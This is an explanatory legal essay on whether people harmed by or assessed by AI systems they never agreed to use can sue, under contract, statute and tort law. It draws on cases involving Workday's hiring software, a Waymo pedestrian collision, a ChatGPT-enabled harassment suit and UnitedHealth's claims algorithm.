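# Enforceable legal claims for people affected by AI systems they do not use

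## Who is affected by an AI system without using it?

AI systems sort job applications, drive cars on public roads and write text about named people. Many of the people affected never chose the system and have no agreement with the company behind it. Whether they can sue when it harms them or decides something about them depends on several areas of law, most of them older than AI: contract, negligence, product liability, discrimination and data protection statutes, and the rules that bind public bodies. These laws differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Much of this law gives rights or powers to others, such as the parties to a contract or a regulator, so an outsider has to show that some part of it also gives them a claim.

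### Developers, deployers, users and everyone else

A developer is the company that builds or trains an AI system. A deployer is an organisation that puts the system to work under its own authority, such as an employer that screens applicants with software bought from a supplier. A user is a person who operates the system or has agreed to its terms. An affected person is anyone the system's output or actions affect, whether or not they are a user.

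EU law has close equivalents for developer and deployer. Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning any person or public body that develops a system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the article, all of which supply or operate systems, and none is for people affected by a system they do not use.

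The EU AI Act covers people affected by AI systems but does not define them. Article 2, in the July 2026 text that appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, extends the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union". The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined an affected person as anyone, or any group, "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system", but the final list of 68 definitions omits the term. The omission is odd but probably harmless, since the phrase means roughly what it appears to mean.

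The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses a different term, "consumer". The bill regulates automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and similar matters, and it defines consumers to include employees and resident job applicants, even if they have bought nothing. The term does not cover a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, because she is not a consumer of the car and the collision involves no decision about her access to a job or a loan.

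In practice the roles overlap. An employer that builds its own screening tool is both provider and deployer under the EU Act, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Colorado's definition of a developer seems to exclude the same employer if nobody else uses the tool, which would make it only a deployer.

The line between user and affected person is even less clear. A job applicant who has to interview with an employer's AI answers its questions and may first have to tick a box accepting its terms. Ticking the box makes her a user. But the employer chose the system, and her only alternative was not to apply. Her position is therefore much closer to that of a pedestrian, who has no say in which cars come down the street, than to that of someone who chooses to open a chatbot at home.

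### An applicant, a pedestrian and a chatbot user's target

Derek Mobley applied for jobs at companies that used recruitment software from the US firm Workday. He alleges that he was rejected for more than 100 positions, according to the trade publication HR Dive. He and four others sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. They allege that in many cases applicants cannot advance unless they satisfy Workday's algorithms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let the age claim go forward on behalf of job seekers aged 40 and over across the country. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for that step as low.

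The defendant in *Mobley* is Workday, the company that made the hiring tool, rather than the employers that used it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, which would make Workday their agent. On that view, a developer can be liable for a decision that looks to the applicant like the employer's.

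On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old pedestrian near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US accident investigators' preliminary report, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph with nobody aboard, having just dropped off a passenger outside the school. The girl got out of a car in the queue on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo car braked, hit her and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries, and a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911. The passenger was a user of the system, but the girl had no dealings with Waymo. In one respect her position is simpler than Mobley's. Waymo both supplies the driving system and operates the car, so she doesn't have to work out whether to blame a developer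 or a deployer.

A San Francisco woman sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under the pseudonym Jane Doe. Her lawyers' complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of clinical-looking psychological reports on her. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He allegedly sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025, and police arrested him in January 2026. This is one side's account, and Doe's lawyers concede that she had no direct access to his chat logs and relied largely on what he had sent her. The question in her suit, as in others against the company, is whether OpenAI owed her anything.

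Doe's story has no deployer in the ordinary sense. Article 2 of the EU Act, as Eduverse reprints it, exempts individuals who use AI in a purely personal activity from a deployer's obligations. A man who did the same thing in Europe would therefore have no duties under the Act, though criminal law and harassment law could still apply. That leaves the company that built and runs the chatbot.

### Duties, claims and remedies

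A duty is something the law requires a company to do. A claim, or cause of action, is a person's legal right to take the company to court for a remedy. Legislators can create a duty without giving anyone a claim, as Colorado's did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the state's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. From then on, if an automated system materially contributes to a deployer's decision to turn someone down, the deployer has thirty days to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can also ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

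If the deployer ignores all of this, the applicant cannot sue over it. The Colorado General Assembly gave enforcement exclusively to the state's attorney general and wrote twice into the statute that it creates no new private right of action (a statutory right of individuals to sue over a breach). Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give the company sixty days to fix a curable violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the extra work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Claims under older law, including discrimination law, remain available, but enforcement of the new duty to explain depends on the attorney general's willingness and time.

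Colorado created an explanation duty, which requires telling a person how a system contributed to a decision about them. The girl in Santa Monica needs a safety duty, meaning a duty to take care that a system does not injure people, or to pay when it does. Her parents might want to know how the car's software classified her, but that explanation would not make the car stop sooner.

Mobley is harder to classify. He says software wrongly kept him from getting jobs, and discrimination law resembles a safety duty because it forbids a harm and makes somebody pay for it. But a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the software treated him unlawfully or just found someone better. An explanation could give him the grounds he needs to bring a case.

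Among other things, Doe wants the court to make OpenAI warn the people whom its own records identify as targets. Although a warning gives people information, its purpose is to prevent injury, so this request belongs with safety.

A successful claim can end in damages (money for harm already done) or an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian 20 feet after a hit-and-run driver struck her. Mathews (2024), in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*, put the settlement at between $8 million and $12 million. The remedy was money, but the parties agreed on the sum privately.

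Doe's first win came on 13 April 2026, four days after she sued, when Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs within the week, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, so the order kept that suspension in place and added access to the logs. Doe had no right to an explanation, but she got the records because her lawsuit let her ask for them.

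A claimant must first have standing, which is the stake a person must show before a court or agency will hear them. The girl in Santa Monica plainly has it, but a neighbour who merely dislikes driverless cars generally doesn't. The claimant must then prove different things under different kinds of liability. Negligence is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care they owed, so the girl's lawyer would have to show that Waymo fell short in how it designed or ran the car. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of the care taken, although in product cases the injured person generally still has to prove a defect.

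### The coach driver's case

Employers have contracts with Workday, passengers with Waymo and subscribers with OpenAI, but Mobley, the girl and Doe are not parties to those contracts. Under the traditional rule, called privity, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so outsiders cannot rely on any promises it contains about safety or fairness. The best-known statement of the rule is *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English Court of Exchequer case about a mail coach.

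Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a coach for the mail run to Holyhead and keep it safe. Other contractors had agreed with the Postmaster-General to provide the horses, and they hired Winterbottom to drive. In August 1840 the coach broke down because of hidden defects and threw Winterbottom from his seat, laming him for life. He sued Wright for failing to keep the coach safe, and all four judges found for Wright.

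The judges' main worry was that liability would have no limit. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, said that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger, "or even any person passing along the road". He used the injured passer-by, now an obvious claimant after a robotaxi crash, as an example of an absurd result. He also thought it unfair that a stranger could reopen matters after Wright had satisfied his customer and settled his accounts. Baron Alderson added that the driver could have avoided the hardship by making himself a party to the contract. That was hardly realistic for a coachman in 1840, and it is impossible for a child crossing a road.

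Winterbottom's lawyer argued that since nobody could sue the Postmaster-General, a public officer, the driver must have a remedy against Wright. Abinger disagreed, saying the driver "may be remediless altogether." Baron Rolfe explained that Wright owed his duty to keep the coach safe to the Postmaster-General, not to the driver. A rejected applicant in Colorado will be in much the same position in 2027, because only an official will be able to enforce the duty that concerns her.

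The decision was in some ways narrower than its reputation. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the founding case of modern British negligence law, Lord Atkin said the court had decided it on a demurrer, meaning on whether the facts as pleaded would support a claim if they were true. In Rolfe's reading, Winterbottom had pleaded a duty that came solely from the contract. That left some room for later judges to ask whether a manufacturer owes care to strangers regardless of what it has promised, as New York's highest court did with a car in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Even Abinger allowed exceptions for people who take on a public duty or create a public nuisance, and for a case in which a father had bought a gun specifically for his son to use.

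Outsiders who want to get around the rule today can try contract law itself, statutes, product liability, negligence, rights to an explanation, regulators or constitutional claims. These routes differ in whether they apply to the developer or the deployer, and in whether they can impose a duty of safety, a duty of explanation or both.

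## When can an outsider enforce a contract between two others?

Contract law has its own exception to the privity rule. An outsider can enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary if the parties made it for that person's benefit. The outsider can sue whoever made the promise. When an employer buys screening software, that is usually the developer, which promises the employer how the product will perform. Because the parties can promise almost anything, outsiders could use the exception to enforce a safety duty, a duty to explain, or both. But American courts have applied it narrowly, and the companies that draft the contracts can usually exclude it.

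### From *Lawrence v. Fox* to the Restatement

In New York in the 1850s, a man called Holly lent Fox $300 for a day. Holly owed Lawrence the same amount, so he told Fox to pay Lawrence, and Fox promised to. Fox didn't pay, Lawrence sued, and Fox objected that he had promised Lawrence nothing. In *Lawrence v Fox* (1859), Judge Gray wrote for New York's highest court that when someone makes a promise for another person's benefit, that person "may bring an action for its breach". Holly's loan was enough to make the promise binding, even though Lawrence had given Fox nothing.

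Two of the six judges in the majority preferred to treat Holly as Lawrence's agent, which would have left the privity rule more or less intact. Judge Comstock dissented. Holly could have changed his mind and asked for the money himself, or released Fox from the promise, and Comstock did not see how Lawrence could have a right that two other people could cancel without asking him.

The law only partly protects outsiders from changes to a contract that benefits them. According to *Third-Party Rights*, a college textbook chapter from Raritan Valley Community College, the parties may generally change or cancel the benefit until the beneficiary sues to enforce the promise, relies on it to her detriment, or accepts it at the request of one of them. An employer and its software supplier could therefore delete a clause protecting job applicants the day before someone who had never heard of the clause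 sent in her CV.

*Lawrence* involved one named creditor and a fixed sum. Later courts faced claims from people who would merely benefit if someone else's contract went well. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, condensed those decisions into its Restatements, which US courts often adopt although they are not binding.

Section 302 of the second *Restatement of Contracts* (1981) separates "intended" beneficiaries, who can sue, from "incidental" ones, who can't. An outsider is an intended beneficiary only if recognising her right is appropriate to carry out the parties' intention. In addition, either performance must pay her money that the promisee (the party that received the promise) owes her, as in Lawrence's case, or the circumstances must indicate that the promisee intends to give her the benefit of the performance. The parties can also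 agree that she has no claim, even if they mean to help her.

Under Section 313, the ordinary rules apply to government contracts unless a suit by an outsider would conflict with the policy of the law authorizing the contract. But a company that contracts with a government to serve the public is not liable to members of the public for damages resulting from its failure to perform, with two exceptions. The contract may provide for that liability, or the government itself may be liable to the injured person, in which case a direct suit against the company must also be consistent with the contract and the statute. Courts often read the section as requiring more from outsiders than they would need to show under a private contract. This affects people whom a benefits agency, school district or police force assesses with software it has bought.

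### Why outsiders usually lose

The public-service cases start from *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A water company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply its fire hydrants. When a fire reached Moch's warehouse, the company failed to provide enough pressure, and the warehouse burned down. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who had allowed an injured driver to sue Buick twelve years earlier in *MacPherson*, rejected Moch's claim. He reasoned that every city contract benefits the public in some sense, so a member of the public must show that the company took on a duty to compensate individuals directly if the benefit failed. He found no sign that the company, which charged $42.50 a year per hydrant, had agreed to insure the city's buildings against fire.

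The outsiders in a California case, *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (1974), were much easier to identify, but they still lost. The US government had contracted with three companies to turn the disused Lincoln Heights jail in Los Angeles into factories, and to train and employ 1,600 disadvantaged local residents there for at least a year. The residents alleged that the companies provided only 276 jobs, wrongfully ended 229 of them, and still received about $1.25 million. Writing for a 4–3 majority, Chief Justice Wright held that the residents were incidental beneficiaries and so could not enforce the contracts. He reasoned that the government wanted to improve the neighbourhood, and that helping individuals was a means to that end.

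Two terms in the contracts weighed heavily against the residents. Disputes went to a government contracting officer, and a company that failed to create a job had to refund the government a fixed amount for it. The majority thought that private suits would interfere with both terms. They distinguished an earlier case in which war veterans recovered from a builder of substandard homes, because the legislation in that case let the government obtain compensation for the veterans. Wright explained that the residents could have sued under a contract that expressly gave a specified class of people a direct right to the benefits, or to damages instead. A public body that wants people to be able to enforce its AI contract has to include such a right deliberately.

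Section 313 doesn't apply to private contracts, but an employee still failed to enforce one that closely resembles a contract for hiring software. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), she claimed to be a beneficiary of her employer's contract with ADP, its payroll provider. The California Supreme Court asked whether she would in fact benefit from the contract, whether helping employees was a motivating purpose of it, and whether letting her sue would fit the parties' objectives and reasonable expectations. It concluded that the employer had hired ADP to help itself with payroll. A court could easily take the same view of an employer that buys software to screen thousands of job applications.

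In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at factories in China, Bangladesh and elsewhere sued Wal-Mart, relying on the code of conduct in its supply contracts. Suppliers promised Wal-Mart that they would respect local labour standards, and Wal-Mart could inspect them and cancel orders. The workers argued that Wal-Mart had promised, through these terms, to monitor the factories. The federal appeals court for the western United States disagreed, because Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not taken on a duty to do so. The promises about working conditions came from the suppliers.

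Jane Doe would run into the same problem if she tried to enforce ChatGPT's terms of use against OpenAI. A rule against harassment is a promise by the user to the company. The terms generally allow the company to suspend an account but don't require it to, so she would need some other source for that duty. She could try to enforce the promise against the user, but she already has a claim against him for harassment.

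The US Supreme Court added another obstacle in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Federal law requires drug manufacturers to sign a standard agreement with the health department capping the prices they charge certain clinics and hospitals. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these facilities, sued manufacturers for overcharging, claiming to be a beneficiary of the agreement. Congress had given such facilities no right to sue under the statute, and the agreement little more than restated the statute's terms. All eight justices who took part held that suing on the contract would in effect be suing under the statute, which the county could not do. Such suits would also have left courts across the country setting prices that Congress had entrusted to one department.

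*Astra* is a problem for anyone hoping to use a contract to get around Colorado's ban on private suits. If a state agency's software contract only repeated the statutory duty to explain an adverse decision, the supplier would argue that the legislature had already denied applicants the right to sue. The case concerned federal law, so a Colorado court would not have to follow it, but I expect the court would find the argument persuasive. A contract meant to give applicants a claim would therefore need to contain promises beyond those already in the statute.

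### England's more generous rule and how companies avoid it

England kept to strict privity much longer. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. She can also enforce a term that purports to confer a benefit on her, unless it appears from the contract that the parties did not intend her to. The contract must identify her by name, class or description, though she need not exist when the parties sign.

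The second route is easier for outsiders to use than section 302. In *Nisshin Shipping v. Cleaves* (2003), the High Court held that an outsider's claim does not fail just because the contract leaves open whether she can enforce it. A company resisting her claim has to show that the contracting parties intended to exclude her. Rejected applicants could therefore probably enforce a promise to "give every rejected applicant a written explanation", even if nobody thought about lawsuits when drafting it.

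Contracts usually address whether outsiders can enforce them. Commercial contracts in England routinely contain a sentence excluding the 1999 Act, and suppliers' standard terms elsewhere have an equivalent. Google's general terms of service, in the version of May 2024, "don't create any legal rights for other people or organizations". Google Cloud, which sells AI models to businesses, has long used a term under which the agreement benefits no third party unless it expressly provides otherwise. Amazon Web Services, which also hosts AI models for business customers, disclaims third-party beneficiary rights in its customer agreement. Under section 302, such a sentence counts as the parties agreeing otherwise, and under the 1999 Act it shows that they intended to exclude outsiders' rights.

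These disclaimers affect only rights under the contract. A pedestrian or a rejected applicant can still sue under negligence or discrimination law, because she never agreed to give up those claims.

### Contracts that name the outsider

The European Commission's standard contractual clauses give outsiders rights they can enforce. EU data protection law restricts sending personal data to countries whose protection the Commission has not approved, and the most common way to do so lawfully is for the sender and recipient to sign these clauses. Clause 3 of the 2021 version lets data subjects, the people the data concern, enforce most of the clauses against either company as third-party beneficiaries. They can claim compensation and sue in the courts of the EU country where they live. The companies may not remove these rights from the contract.

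The parties must also choose the law of a member state that allows third-party rights. Ireland, where several of the largest US technology companies have their European headquarters, still had a strict privity rule, so in 2021 its government made a regulation allowing people to enforce the clauses there.

One version of the clauses, for recipients that decide for themselves why and how to use the data, already contains a duty to explain. The recipient generally may not make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, unless she explicitly consents or local law authorises it with safeguards. If it makes one, it must tell her the logic involved and let her contest the decision before a human. A supplier that only processes applications on an employer's instructions signs a different version, in which it promises mainly to help the employer respond to her. Whether a software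 company owes her an explanation under the contract may therefore depend on a classification she will never have seen.

The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI take the more usual approach, in which the supplier makes its promises to the buyer. The 2023 draft for high-risk systems requires the supplier to help the public body explain an individual decision to the people affected. That is the right content for an explanation duty, but the supplier owes it to the public body rather than to the people affected.

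A California lawsuit about televisions is testing whether a licence can give strangers enforceable rights without clearly naming them. Vizio's smart TVs contain software under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which lets anyone distribute a program if they share its source code, the text programmers write. One way to comply is to offer the code to "any third party". Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio TV in 2018, asked for the code, and sued in 2021 after what it considered inadequate answers. It is suing as a buyer, not as an author of the software, and stresses in its *Current Status of Vizio Case* that it wants no money.

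Vizio first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that the licence was a matter of copyright, not contract. A federal judge sent it back to state court in May 2022, as LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022) reported. In December 2023, the state court refused to end the case before trial. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) treats that ruling as notable mainly because it let the third-party beneficiary theory go forward.

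In December 2025 the nonprofit seemed close to winning on a different theory, that it had a direct contract with Vizio. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports that Judge Sandy Leal tentatively found that Vizio had made such a contract when the nonprofit's systems administrator asked for the code. She tentatively rejected the beneficiary theory, mostly on procedural grounds. Her final ruling in February 2026 decided neither point. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), she found that the beneficiary question was unsettled and depended on disputed evidence about the licence's intent and scope. The direct-contract theory also needed a trial, because the parties disagreed about who had asked for the code and when.

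Between those rulings, on 23 December, the judge ruled that GPLv2 does not oblige Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software. The nonprofit replied that it had never asked for TVs to keep working after modification, and called the ruling irrelevant. In June 2026 the nonprofit was listing the trial for 10 to 19 August (Washington, 2026, *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*). By then, nearly five years after it sued, no court had decided whether a buyer is a third-party beneficiary of the licence.

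Even a win would help affected people only indirectly, because a TV buyer has paid for the product and a rejected applicant has bought nothing. The case is useful to the applicant for its remedy: a judge can order a company to hand over information it promised, without requiring the person asking to put a monetary value on going without it.

### A clause for rejected applicants

An employer that wanted applicants to have enforceable rights against its software supplier could put something like this in the purchase agreement:

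> The supplier makes two promises to the employer and to every person who applies for a job through the system. First, it will test the system before first use and once a year afterwards to see whether it rejects people of any race, sex or age group at a higher rate than others, and it will publish the results. Second, within 30 days of a request, it will tell a rejected applicant in writing what score or ranking she received, what information about her produced it, and what counted most against her. The parties intend these promises to give applicants rights of their own. An applicant may sue the supplier in an ordinary court for an order that it keep its promises, for $500 if it fails to answer her request, and for any loss she can prove. No other term of this agreement limits that right, and no later change to the agreement affects anyone who has already applied.

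The sentence about the parties' intention meets the first condition of section 302, because the parties have agreed to recognise the applicant's right. The employer owes applicants no money, so the clause cannot meet the second condition in the way the contract in *Lawrence* did. It must rely on the employer's intention to give applicants the benefit.

It is clear enough that the explanation is meant to benefit the affected person, because it is of no obvious use to anyone else. Testing is more doubtful, because an employer also wants test results to protect itself from discrimination suits. Without the express wording, a court might follow *Goonewardene* and find that this protection was the real purpose. The phrase "no other term" is meant to defeat the supplier's standard disclaimer.

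The rest of the clause addresses the reasons the other claims failed. The supplier "will test", whereas Wal-Mart was only allowed to inspect. The clause requires specific tests and a specific statement, so it doesn't just copy a statute as the agreement in *Astra* did. If the buyer is a city, the clause expressly makes the supplier liable to members of the public, as section 313 requires, though the city would have to check that the law authorising the purchase allows this. The last line partly addresses the problem raised by Comstock, but the parties can still drop the clause for future applicants.

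American courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that works as a penalty, so the $500 should be a reasonable estimate of the loss a missing explanation causes, though that loss is hard to measure. Without a fixed sum, an applicant would have to prove her loss, and the only substantial loss is usually the job. With no explanation to work from, she would have to show that she would have been hired. The order to perform is probably worth more to her than the money.

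The main difficulty is getting anyone to agree to a clause that lets outsiders enforce the contract. The supplier takes on thousands of potential claimants and will charge for the risk, so the employer pays more for a clause that may produce evidence against it. The most likely buyers are public bodies, or employers whose unions bargain for the clause.

### Arbitration clauses and damage caps

A beneficiary can enforce only what the supplier promised, and the supplier can generally raise the same defences against her as against the other party. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, the cap applies to her too. If it requires disputes to go to private arbitration, she will probably have to arbitrate.

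An outsider who enforces a contract can be bound by its arbitration clause, as in *International Paper v. Schwabedissen* (2000). International Paper bought an industrial saw through a distributor, then sued the German manufacturer on the manufacturer's contract with the distributor. International Paper had never signed that contract, which provided for arbitration in Geneva. A federal appeals court held that it could not claim the contract's warranties while refusing the arbitration clause, so it was bound by the arbitration it had already lost. Section 8 of the English Act has the same effect, treating an outsider who enforces a term as a party to an arbitration agreement covering that term. In *Nisshin*, the High Court accepted the brokers' claim to beneficiary rights and sent them to arbitration.

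A stranger suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, generally avoids these restrictions because her claim doesn't depend on the contract. The girl hit by a Waymo car in Santa Monica had agreed to nothing, so she isn't bound by any arbitration clause the passenger accepted, and no limit in the passenger's terms reduces what she can recover. Becoming a beneficiary of the contract would leave someone with injuries like hers worse off unless the contract promised something that tort law doesn't provide.

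A person who wants an explanation, however, often has no tort claim to fall back on. Under the model clause, the cap and the arbitration term therefore do not apply, though a supplier's lawyers would presumably strike out that provision first. Applicants who tick a box accepting the software company's own terms are also bound by the arbitration clause as parties, which may cover discrimination claims as well.

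### People who have their own contract with the deployer

Some affected people have their own contract with the organization that uses the AI system, so they don't need to be beneficiaries of anyone else's. Members of a health insurance plan, for example, may never use the software that assesses their treatment, but they have a contract with the insurer that does. Families of older patients are relying on such contracts in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which they filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

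The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that replace the US government's health insurance for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay against their doctors' advice. According to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, the suit included claims for breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith.

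On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the patients' state-law claims against UnitedHealth but let the contract-based ones proceed. He later confirmed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), that the remaining claims covered only breaches of the plan's own coverage document. The patients argue that the plan promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians but used an algorithm instead. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) adds that members paid premiums for a claims-review service they did not get, and would have paid less had they known. Under that argument, the patients would not have to prove that a doctor would have approved each patient's care.

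The contract claim has also given plan members access to some information about the tool. UnitedHealth Group argued in its *Defendants Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that how it designed nH Predict was irrelevant to a dispute about plan terms. In March a judge ordered it to hand over internal records on whether the technology was meant to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's case page, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plan had not promised members an explanation of the algorithm, but the insurer's promise about who would decide coverage made the design relevant.

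The court has not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke the contract. In May 2026 it extended the deadline for the patients' expert evidence on class certification to 14 September. Certification decides whether the case can cover everyone in the same position. UnitedHealth filed another amended answer on 4 September, after a dispute over a defence that the patients said it had raised far too late. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no ruling on certification.

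A claim of this kind is against the deployer and can cover anything the deployer has promised, but the deployer decides what to promise. If an insurer's plan documents for next year no longer said that physicians take part in reviewing claims, next year's patients would lose this argument under contract law.

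## How do courts decide whether a statute lets people sue?

Unlike a contract, a statute can bind a company that would never have agreed to its terms. Legislators can impose a duty of safety or explanation on developers, deployers or both. But a statute can protect people without letting them sue, as in Colorado. Speed limits protect pedestrians, yet a pedestrian can't sue a driver just for speeding, because legislators left enforcement to officials. Legislators often prefer this arrangement because officials can ignore trivial breaches and apply a rule consistently, and companies face one enforcer instead of thousands.

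Many statutes impose a duty without saying who may enforce it, so a judge has to decide whether the legislature meant to let individuals sue. If the judge decides it did, those individuals have what lawyers call an implied right of action. American federal courts once found such rights readily but now almost never do.

### From *Borak* to *Sandoval*

Courts' willingness to infer a right to sue peaked with *J.I. Case v. Borak* (1964). Carl Borak owned shares in a farm machinery company and alleged that its managers had won approval for a merger with a misleading proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. Federal law banned misleading proxy statements but did not expressly let shareholders sue over them. The Supreme Court allowed the suit, concluding that courts should supply whatever remedies Congress's purpose required. The federal securities regulator had told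 the justices that it examined more than 2,000 proxy statements a year and had no time to check the facts behind them. If Colorado's AI law had not settled whether people could sue, an applicant could have made the same argument by pointing to the state's small enforcement budget.

Eleven years later the Court became more cautious. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), a shareholder of Bethlehem Steel sued the company's directors over advertisements during the 1972 presidential campaign, relying on a criminal ban on corporate election spending. The justices unanimously rejected the claim and set out four factors for future cases, which the Supreme Court restated in *California v. Sierra Club* (1981):

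- whether Congress passed the statute for the special benefit of a class that includes the plaintiff
- whether there is any sign that Congress meant to create or deny a private remedy
- whether private suits would fit the purposes of the legislation
- whether the subject traditionally belongs to state law

The first factor would favor a rejected applicant who relies on a duty to explain rejections. It weighed against the Sierra Club because Congress had banned obstructions in navigable rivers to benefit the public at large.

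The four factors still let judges weigh policy, but the Court largely ended that in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driving-licence tests only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take them. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applied to the state because it accepted federal money. Section 601 of Title VI bans intentional discrimination by race, colour or national origin, and everyone agreed that individuals could sue under it. But Sandoval relied on a Justice Department regulation, made under section 602, that also banned methods with a discriminatory effect. Two lower courts ruled for her.

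The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that judges must look for evidence that Congress intended "not just a private right but also a private remedy". Without that evidence, they cannot allow a suit, however useful it would be. Congress wrote section 601 around the protected individual ("no person" shall suffer discrimination), but in section 602 it instructed federal agencies to carry out section 601. It also gave those agencies their own means of enforcement, including cutting off funds, which Scalia took as a sign that it did not want private suits as well. Nor could the Justice Department's regulation create a right to sue that Congress had not created.

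Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that every federal appeals court to decide the question had allowed such suits. He argued that the Court had too, in *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979), where a 39-year-old woman objected to medical schools' age limits because women were more likely than men to have interrupted their education. The majority read *Cannon* as a case about intentional discrimination.

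*Sandoval* matters for AI because people sorted by software are more likely to have evidence of its effects than of anyone's intentions. Suppose a hospital that takes federal money uses a program that refers Black patients for extra care less often than equally sick white patients. *Sandoval* bars the Black patients from suing under Title VI over that disparity alone. The Justice Department dropped the rule against discriminatory effects from its own regulations in December 2025, so public enforcement of it has shrunk too. In employment law, by contrast, Congress expressly lets workers sue over discriminatory effects.

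The Court reasoned similarly in June 2026, in *FS Credit v. Saba*. An investor, Saba Capital, wanted courts to rescind, or cancel, contracts that it said violated the Investment Company Act of 1940. The Act says that a court "may not deny rescission at the instance of any party" unless fairness requires it. Six justices held that this did not create a right to sue, although the wording closely resembles one. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Investment Company Act Of 1940 Does Not Create* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that for a cause of action to exist "we would have to create it". The majority read the provision as instructions for judges in cases already properly before them. According to the law firm Dechert, the majority also noted that the section had no rights-creating language and did not protect a particular class of people. Mentioning a remedy is therefore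 not enough to let people sue if Congress doesn't say who is entitled to it.

### Suing state officials under section 1983

Someone harmed by a public body in the United States may also be able to enforce a federal statute through section 1983, which Congress first enacted in 1871. It lets people sue anyone who uses state authority to deprive them of rights under the Constitution "and laws". Section 1983 itself provides the remedy, so the plaintiff only has to show that the statute she relies on gives her a right. These claims are mainly available against public bodies that deploy AI, such as a state benefits agency that uses scoring software. A private developer normally can't be sued this way unless it is exercising the state's power.

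In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), the Court confirmed that "laws" included ordinary federal statutes, not only civil rights laws. That seemed to allow a great many suits, since Congress attaches conditions to most of the money it gives the states. For much of the time since, the Court has been narrowing that ruling.

In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that people can sue under section 1983 to enforce a federal statute only if Congress unambiguously gave them a right, not merely a benefit or an interest. A university employee had told the state's teacher-certification office about allegations of sexual misconduct against a student who hoped to become a teacher. The student sued under a federal law on the privacy of student records, and a jury awarded him more than $1.1 million, including $450,000 for the disclosure. The Supreme Court threw out the privacy award. Chief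 Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress had addressed the law to the secretary of education, telling him not to fund institutions with a policy of releasing records, and that this was "two steps removed" from the interests of students and parents (quoted in Education Week, 2002).

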